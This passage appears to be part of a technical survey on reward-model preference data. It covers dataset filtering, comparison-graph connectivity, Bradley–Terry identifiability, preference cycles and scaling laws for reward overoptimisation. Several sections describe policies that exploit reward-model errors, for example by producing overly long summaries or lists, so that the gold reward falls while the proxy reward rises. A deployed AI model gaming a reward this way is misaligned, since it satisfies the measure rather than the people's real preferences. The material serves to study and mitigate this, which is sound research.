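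Better training results also don't show that a map has found the weak regions. Most of these experiments measure average performance after removing pairs from the whole dataset, and a filter can raise the average while removing many of the pairs on one topic. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to check the labels in five public datasets. The model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them, but a higher share in the fifth, which consists entirely of programming tasks. If a developer pooled these datasets and deleted every pair whose label didn't match the scores, the programming dataset would lose the smallest share of its pairs and become a larger part of the mixture.

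Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by reward or by prompt quality alone was not enough. Their mixture, which also accounted for task type, did better than the best single dataset while using 30% fewer pairs. A developer who removes hard pairs should likewise check how many remain on each topic.

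## What sparse or contradictory comparisons can determine

Having enough pairs on a topic doesn't guarantee that a reward model can rank the responses in it. Annotators could make thousands of comparisons among six responses and still leave two groups that nobody compared with each other. A graph makes such gaps visible. Each response is a node, and an edge joins two responses if annotators compared them. (The graph density measure described earlier uses a different graph, which links pairs with similar features.)

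### Two triangles of responses

If annotators compare six responses to one prompt in two groups of three, covering every pair within each group, the graph consists of two separate triangles. Adding 10 points to every score in one triangle changes none of the predicted choices for the compared pairs, so the data can rank responses within each triangle but not across the two.

A standard measure of how well a graph hangs together is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 for every edge. It equals

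$$\lambda_2 = \min_{\theta}\; \frac{\sum_{\text{edges } ij} (\theta_i - \theta_j)^2}{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all sets of scores that add up to zero, except all zeros. The numerator measures how much a change in the scores affects the compared pairs. If some large change hardly affects them, the eigenvalue is small and the comparisons cannot rule that change out.

| Compared pairs | $\lambda_2$ | Standard error of a reward gap across the triangles |
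|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles (6 pairs) | 0 | No estimate possible |
| Two triangles and one joining pair (7) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Every pair among the six responses (15) | 6 | 0.22 |

The last column assumes 420 labels spread evenly over the compared pairs, choices close to 50/50, and two responses outside the joining pair. The joined triangles would need over three times as many labels as the full design to match its precision. Within a triangle, though, their standard error is 0.21, about as good as the full design's. The scores that give the minimum put the two triangles at opposite ends of the scale, so they also show where the weak link is.

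The pair joining the two triangles needs more than one label. With a single label, raising every score in the winner's triangle by the same amount always lowers the training loss, so the fitted gap between the triangles grows without limit.

### What preference data encode

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $P_{12}$ be the probability that a random row of the dataset has this prompt with $y_1$ preferred and $y_2$ rejected, and let $P_{21}$ be the probability of the reverse. The preference information in the data is then the share of comparisons that each response wins against each other one:

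$$\omega_{12} = \frac{P_{12}}{P_{12} + P_{21}}$$

They prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent these shares if and only if every response has a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that, for all compared pairs,

$$\frac{P_{12}}{P_{21}} = \frac{h(x,y_1)}{h(x,y_2)}$$

The reward is then $\log h$. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C six to one.

The condition holds automatically if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two separate sources and are drawn independently. The reward is then the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as preferred than as rejected:

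$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

If a developer takes all the preferred responses from a large model and all the rejected ones from a small model, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but the reward measures how typical a response is of the large model, in style as well as quality. If someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data.

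When no reward can reproduce the shares, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, the one that minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collected, even with unlimited labels. In the earlier example from Xing, A narrowly beats both B and C, but B's clear win over C gives B the highest reward. If annotators rarely compared B with C, the same preferences would give A the highest reward.

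### Margin and connectivity

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, a limited number of labels leaves errors in the fitted reward. An error reverses the order of two responses only if it is larger than their margin, which is the true reward gap between them. Pukdee and colleagues bound the size of these errors with a quantity that extends the eigenvalue above to any kind of reward model. They define the connectivity degree as

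$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{V_{\text{train}}(f,g)}{V_{\text{test}}(f,g)}$$

where the two terms measure how much the reward functions $f$ and $g$ disagree on the training comparisons and on the test responses:

$$V_{\text{train}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{\widetilde{P}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big], \qquad V_{\text{test}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\, \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,y) - g(x,y)\big]$$

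Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of reward functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f = f(x,y) - f(x,y')$ is the reward gap under $f$. $\widetilde{P}$ is the distribution of compared pairs, regardless of which response won, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses the reward model will score. Connectivity is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ a lot on responses from $Q$.

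If each of $m$ responses to one prompt has its own score and $Q$ is uniform, connectivity equals $m\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is calculated with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. Connectivity is then 0.38 for the joined triangles and 2.4 for the full design. The gap is smaller than the one between the unweighted $\lambda_2$ values, 0.44 and 6, because the shares add up to one, so extra edges don't count as extra data.

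With $\hat r$ for the fitted reward, $r^*$ for the true one and $n$ for the number of pairs, the error bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_{\text{pair}}}\big[(\Delta_{\hat r} - \Delta_{r^*})^2\big] \lesssim \frac{\text{Comp}}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}, \qquad \text{Comp} = \frac{1}{c_B}\left(M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + R_S\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $R_S$ measures how well the model could fit random labels, $c_B$ and $M_B$ depend on the largest reward allowed, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The bound assumes that the true reward is one the model can learn. It leads to a guarantee for accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order:

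$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \geq k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right]$$

where $D$ is a constant. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the second term is 5 points at $k=1$, accuracy is at least 85%. Halving the connectivity doubles the second term and lowers this guarantee to 80%. The constants are unknown, so a developer can use the bound to compare designs but not to predict an accuracy.

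Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on 16 artificial items whose true rewards came from a small neural network. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, made them easier to learn from few pairs because it widened the smallest margins. In another experiment, they kept the reward fixed and varied the rejected responses. Connectivity was 3.97 when these were skewed slightly toward low scores, but fell to 0.03 when nearly all were very bad and to 0.006 when nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

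They then chose the rejected responses to make connectivity as high as possible, and multiplied the true reward by different factors to vary the margins. Connectivity rose every time. Accuracy improved only for the larger factors, where margins were wide and low connectivity had been limiting accuracy. With small factors, annotators' choices were close to random, and higher connectivity did not help.

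### Responses that nobody compared

Preference data for reward models typically compare each response only once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. If each of $N$ responses is compared once, the dataset has $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating a separate score for every response takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. As a graph of responses, the 161,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF would form up to 161,000 separate pieces, and $\lambda_2$ would be zero however good the labels were.

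Reward models can still learn from such data because they compute scores from a shared representation instead of fitting each response's score separately. If a comparison of two travel answers changes the weight on detail, it also changes the score of every other detailed answer. Two responses that nobody compared are therefore linked if they share features with responses that somebody did compare. The graph of responses leaves out these links, so it greatly understates how much a reward model can learn.

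Connectivity takes them into account through $\mathcal{H}$. For a linear reward, and with $Q'$ for the distribution of the test pairs, it becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \min_{w}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\widetilde P}[(w^\top z)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[(w^\top z)^2]}$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two embeddings. Suppose the embedding has two unrelated features, length and whether the response contains a table. Lengths vary equally in the training and test pairs, but exactly one response has a table in 1% of the training pairs and in 50% of the test pairs. The connectivity is then $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and the $w$ that gives the minimum puts all its weight on tables. A developer would learn both that the data have a weak spot and what it is. The calculation needs no labels for the test pairs, so the developer could use responses from the current policy.

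Connectivity can overstate what the comparisons determine when the representation is wrong. If an embedding puts "you can take these drugs together" and "you cannot take these drugs together" at the same point, every reward function built on it scores them equally. Connectivity is measured only over those reward functions, so it can be high even though the model cannot learn to tell the two statements apart. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that the reward gaps predicted by a neural reward model converge to the true ones with enough comparisons, but the proof also assumes that the true reward depends only on the embedding.

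Connectivity also depends on the class of reward functions $\mathcal{H}$. Enlarging $\mathcal{H}$ can lower connectivity but never raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more functions. If connectivity is low for linear rewards, it is therefore also low for any more flexible class that includes them, but high connectivity for linear rewards may not carry over to the larger class.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained linear reward models on embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by a public reward model. The margins in the table come from the trained models.

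| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

They conclude that connectivity explains differences that margins don't, since SHP did better than HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins. But four datasets are little evidence for a two-factor theory, and the connectivity values look unreliable. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set, below SHP. Connectivity is a minimum over directions in embeddings with 4,096 features, so it may mostly reflect directions that hardly vary in the sample.

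Another way to join the pieces is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* recommends. Such responses tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In one of its examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varied as much between prompts as between responses to one prompt, they would label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. But part of the gain would come from recognising which prompt has better answers on average, which doesn't help a policy choose between two answers to the same prompt.

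### Best-of-N comparisons

Many developers build preference pairs by generating $N$ responses to a prompt, then labeling the best as preferred and either a random one or the worst as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that changing $N$ moves margin and connectivity in opposite directions.

Their simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the same model. Let $F(y)$ be the share of that model's responses that are no better than $y$. If no single response is very likely, the reward gap that training aims for is

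$$r(y) - r(y') = (N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

A larger $N$ widens every gap, but it also makes comparisons between two mediocre responses rare, because the best of many candidates is seldom mediocre.

| $N$ | Gap between the 90th and 60th percentiles | Pairs with both responses below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.0008% |

As $N$ grows, the graph approaches a star with the best response at its centre. If the developer always rejects the worst response, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and the worst.

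On artificial data, a large $N$ gave better accuracy when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs onward $N=2$ was at least as good. With 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ were as good as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The larger $N$ needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. On these prompts, a small $N$ never overtook a large one, possibly because the test pairs did not cover all kinds of response evenly. The loss of connectivity has therefore caused visible harm only in the artificial data.

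The mix of candidates also matters, because the gap between two responses grows faster with $N$ if more of the model's responses fall between them in quality. On SafeRLHF, generating more low-scoring candidates improved accuracy and generating more high-scoring ones reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the mediocre responses that lie between harmful and acceptable ones.

### A cycle that looks like indifference

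Sparse data can also hide contradictions. The number of independent cycles in a comparison graph equals its edges minus its nodes plus its connected components. Two joined triangles, for example, have two independent cycles. If each response appears in only one comparison, the graph has no cycles, so some reward function fits the labels perfectly, even if the annotators' preferences are cyclic.

Suppose annotators do compare all three pairs, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. This can happen even if everyone is consistent. For example, one third of people might rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes such majority cycles, known as Condorcet cycles, as a possible result of averaging people's preferences. Cycles can also arise if people judge each pair on a different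 quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles from UltraFeedback this way, using its separate ratings for aspects such as honesty and helpfulness.

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it did for the earlier cycle among the three summaries. It would also give them equal rewards if everyone were indifferent and chose by coin flip. The training loss is 0.69 per comparison in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by the rewards or the loss.

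A policy that always answers with A does no harm if people are indifferent, but in the cycle two-thirds of people would prefer C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single reward and looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats. In the cycle, that mixture gives each response a third of the time.

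To detect a cycle, a developer can collect repeated labels on all three pairs and add up the log-odds:

$$C = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C \succ A)}{P(A \succ C)}$$

Xing proves that a reward function can reproduce a connected set of comparisons exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every cycle. The sum is zero under indifference and $3\log 2 = 2.08$ in the example. About 25 labels on each pair would give an 80% chance of detecting this cycle at the 5% significance level. Ordinary preference datasets don't compare all three pairs in a triple or label the same pair repeatedly, so the test requires new labels.

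Xing could run it on Chatbot Arena because users there vote on the same models repeatedly. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models and 74 pairs, with 43 independent cycles. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. After allowing for noise, the best single score per model lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, while the cycle of A, B and C would lose 0.08. A single scale therefore fits these votes well on average. However, the votes for each pair of models are pooled over many prompts, which could average out stronger cycles among answers to one prompt.

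Pukdee and colleagues added cycles to artificial data and confirmed that the fitted reward does not reveal them. With 131,072 pairs, the reward was about equally close to its target with or without the cycles, because each cycle gives every response in it as many extra wins as extra losses. But the average error in predicted choice probabilities rose from 2.8 percentage points without the cycles to 6.6 with them.

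### How the size of the representation changes the picture

A reward model can represent a disagreement only if its embedding distinguishes the responses involved. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the reward model's excess loss, the amount above the lowest loss any model could reach, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences over the embedded responses that no single reward can reproduce.

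They use the same two-in-three cycle as an example. If the embedding cannot tell A from C, B beats one of them two times in three and loses to the other two times in three, so B's record against them looks like an even split. The agreement cost is then zero, and all of the 0.057 excess loss is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses reduces the embedding loss to zero, but it also exposes the cycle, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

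Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that very small and very large embeddings can both be suboptimal.

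When a larger embedding keeps everything in the smaller one, a reward built on it can match any reward built on the smaller one, so the lowest possible total cannot go up. The measured rise therefore needs another explanation, at least for rewards trained to minimise this loss, and it probably comes from how the rewards were fitted. Large embeddings can cause overfitting when labels are scarce, but that is a different problem from cycles.

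Shrinking the embedding would therefore make A and C indistinguishable to the reward model without resolving the contradiction in the data. The developer could no longer find the cycle by examining the preferences in that embedding.

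## How far a reward model can be optimised on a given amount of data

A flawed reward model can still improve a policy if the developer stops optimising in time. The safe amount of optimisation depends partly on the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and researchers have tried to express this relationship as a formula.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the problem measurable by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, and used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised policies against them. The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

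Over-optimisation also occurs when people judge the outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies with different amounts of optimisation against one reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but strong optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

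Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the gold reward then rises half as much as the proxy reward, and never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data, which means the data lack coverage. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

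Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are fairly common, is another possible cause of overoptimisation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with such noise a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the original model, even when it is penalised for moving away from that model. But the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

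### Measuring the amount of optimisation

Researchers usually measure optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy keeps only a share $s$ of the original model's responses, in their original proportions, the divergence is $\log(1/s)$. A divergence of 8 nats corresponds to keeping about one response in 3,000.

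Best-of-$N$ selection is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The developer draws $N$ responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training a policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which researchers had long taken to be its exact value. The bound is nearly exact when each response is very unlikely, as with long texts, but if a model has only two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however large $N$ is.

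| $N$ | KL divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gain in gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-$N$ gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25 nats. They chose the best-of-$N$ formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

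Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$N$ for a similar improvement, so a number of nats that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well there, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

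Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more preference data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did.

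### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the amount of data. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy diverge from the original model by at most $K$ nats. If $\Delta$ is the policy's average gold reward minus $\mu$, then

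$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ holds because the original model chooses without knowing the rewards. A standard inequality about KL divergence then gives, for every $t > 0$,

$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the limit as tight as possible, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ takes four steps:

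1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses.
2. A response that nobody compared keeps its expected reward of $\mu$, because the rewards are independent and the labels contain no information about it. Choosing it adds nothing to the gain on average, however highly the proxy scores it.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed that of a policy that always picks the best compared response suited to the prompt. On average, at most $2pM$ responses qualify.
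4. The best of $m$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean on average. The number of suitable responses varies and can be zero, so the exact bound has $1+2pM$ in place of $m$.

The logarithm appears because the best draw in a large sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. The formula in step 4 gives a limit of 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million.

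Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the upper bound. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which gives their full ranking. When $K$ and the number of suitable responses are large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound. With enough comparisons, this holds even if there are random labelling errors, because each response's share of wins still shows roughly where it ranks.

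The gain in this model depends heavily on which responses are compared. If each response appears in only one comparison, as in most preference datasets, a label shows only that a response beat one other random response. The expected reward of a winner is $0.56\sigma$ above the mean, so the gain can't exceed that, however many comparisons there are. Real reward models avoid this limit by learning features that responses share, which this model excludes by treating rewards as independent.

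### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, drew 600 responses to each from a small language model, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. To test each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$N$ for many values of $N$, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward.

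They also tested exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 responses in proportion to $e^{b\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and a larger $b$ means stronger optimisation. This approximates the best policy under the RLHF objective without training a policy.

The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gain that each type of curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

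| Proxy size, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless, best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

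The researchers generated the noisy labels by drawing each choice from the Bradley–Terry model, so 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold reward. The trend persisted, which is consistent with the earlier finding that random flips can leave a reward model's ranking intact. These flips fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards, where they matter least. The test doesn't include mistakes that annotators share.

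The good fit doesn't confirm the theory behind the formula. The test prompts were new and nobody had compared any of the test responses, so the theorem, taken literally, would predict no gain. The proxies improved because they generalised from other prompts. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a rough measure of such generalisation but don't estimate it. Their fitted curves also have a free starting level and slope, so the fit tests the shape of the growth but not the height of the ceiling.

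Adding comparisons also added prompts and training steps. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the number of steps rose from one to 500. The earlier result about repeated training suggests that the extra steps alone wouldn't explain the improvement, but the greater variety of prompts might explain much of it.

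### What more comparisons buy

By the bare formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 40%:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log 300{,}000}}{\sqrt{\log 600}} = \frac{3.55}{2.53} \approx 1.40$$

Raising it by another 10% would take about 4.2 million comparisons. A reward model's held-out accuracy also improves slowly with more data. Stiennon and colleagues found that it rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons.

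The 40% figure ignores $p$, however. If only one response in a thousand suits a prompt, the full bound nearly triples over the same range, because the smallest dataset contains hardly any relevant comparisons. Additional data therefore help more where a developer has few relevant comparisons, even if the dataset is large overall.

The formula also suggests setting the divergence budget $K$ to about $\log(pM)$. With a smaller budget, the developer gives up some possible improvement, and with a larger one, the policy may start to exploit errors in the proxy. But the budget depends on $p$. For 300,000 comparisons, it is 12.6 nats if $p$ is 1 and 5.7 nats if $p$ is one in a thousand, which correspond to best-of-$N$ sampling with about 800,000 and 800 samples. Without an estimate of $p$, the rule is too loose for deciding when to stop optimising.

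Staying within the budget doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because the theorem limits a policy's gains but not its losses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study these losses in a similar model. They measure how many bits of information a proxy contains about the true reward, and $M$ two-way labels can supply at most $M$ bits. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that optimises a proxy with too little information does far worse than one that acts at random. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results.

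### Equal amounts of data, different results

The formula depends on the total number of comparisons, so it can't show which regions are weak. Two datasets of 300,000 comparisons have the same $\log M$ even if one has 3,000 comparisons about medicines and the other has none. But the argument about uncompared responses applies to each region separately. If nothing learned elsewhere carries over to medicines, the second dataset supports no improvement there, and optimisation can only follow the proxy's errors.

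*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides evidence that location matters. Wolf and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning instead of selecting among samples. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, with responses from the latest policy and labels from a gold reward model. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it, restarting from the original language model.

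In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. In the fourth round, a reward model trained on the comparisons from all four rounds gave the best results, but one trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also prevented the collapse. The comparisons in that batch came from policies that had moved away from the original model, which improved coverage.

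How far a reward model can be optimised also depends on how it learns from the data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, using one dataset of about 21,800 pairs labelled by a larger gold model, and then used these judges to train policies. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict, the policy peaked at a gold rating of 803 before falling to 501. A judge of the same size that answered directly produced a peak of 961, although it was less accurate on fixed pairs. The gold model also answers directly, which may favour that judge, and a small check with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

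The safe amount of optimisation can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a bound on best-of-$N$'s shortfall for each prompt. The bound depends on the reward model's error on that prompt and on how likely the original model is to produce good responses. $N$ has to be large enough to find a good response but small enough not to select for the reward model's errors, and a developer may have no way to know the limit for a particular prompt.

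## Detecting responses that lie outside the preference data

The amount of preference data puts a rough limit on how far a developer can optimise a policy, but it doesn't identify which of the policy's responses have gone wrong. A developer can compute how far each new response lies from the ones that annotators compared. Unlike kDN and instance hardness, this distance doesn't require labels, which the policy's new responses don't have.

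This distance is a useful warning only if overoptimised responses lie where the preference data has few comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found mixed evidence for this in *Helping or Herding?*, which compared optimised policies' responses with the preference data. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, optimisation roughly doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the post. The preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but both were much shorter than the policy's, which were clearly outside the range of the data.

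On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy started answering in lists, which made up about half of its responses by the end, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. Even at that rate, if lists occur independently in the two responses of a pair, exactly one is a list in about 15% of pairs, or over 3,000 of the roughly 22,000 pairs that trained the reward model. Each new list could therefore look ordinary, and only the frequency of lists would be unusual. A score for single responses could miss this kind of overoptimization, but counting lists would reveal it.

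### The confidence width

If the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, there is a standard measure of how well the training pairs determine a reward gap. Write $z_i$ for the difference vectors of the training pairs, and $d$ for the difference between a new response and some reference response to the same prompt, such as one from the original model. The reference is necessary because preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The confidence width is

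$$\text{width}(d) = \sqrt{d^\top V d}, \qquad V = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number, called the regularisation, that keeps the inverse well defined. The sum measures how much the training pairs vary in each direction. Suppose that annotators made 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail, and one comparison between responses that differ by one unit of table formatting. With $\lambda = 1$, the widths for a new difference of one unit are as follows.

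| Feature that differs | Comparisons | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 100 | $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.10$ |
| Tables | 1 | $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ |
| A feature that never differed | 0 | $1/\sqrt{1} = 1$ |

Multiplying the width by a suitable constant gives a margin of error for the reward gap. In the earlier example of eight pairs that differed in detail, a new pair at 9 has a width of 1.5, while none of the original eight exceeds 0.6. The width corrects a mistake in kDN, which had ranked the pair at 9 as the easiest of all.

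The formula doesn't use the labels, so a developer can compute the width for the policy's responses as soon as the policy generates them. For the same reason, 100 wrong labels give the same narrow width as 100 right ones.

Pessimistic methods subtract a multiple of the width from the fitted reward and optimise the result. Suppose one response differs from the reference by a unit of detail and has a fitted reward 1.0 higher, while another differs by a unit of table formatting and has a fitted reward 1.3 higher. Ordinary optimisation chooses the second. Subtracting the width once gives scores of 0.90 and 0.59, so a pessimistic method chooses the first. With a multiplier below about 0.5, the second response would stay ahead. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that, for linear rewards, a policy trained on the plain fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds,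 provided the data meet a coverage condition.

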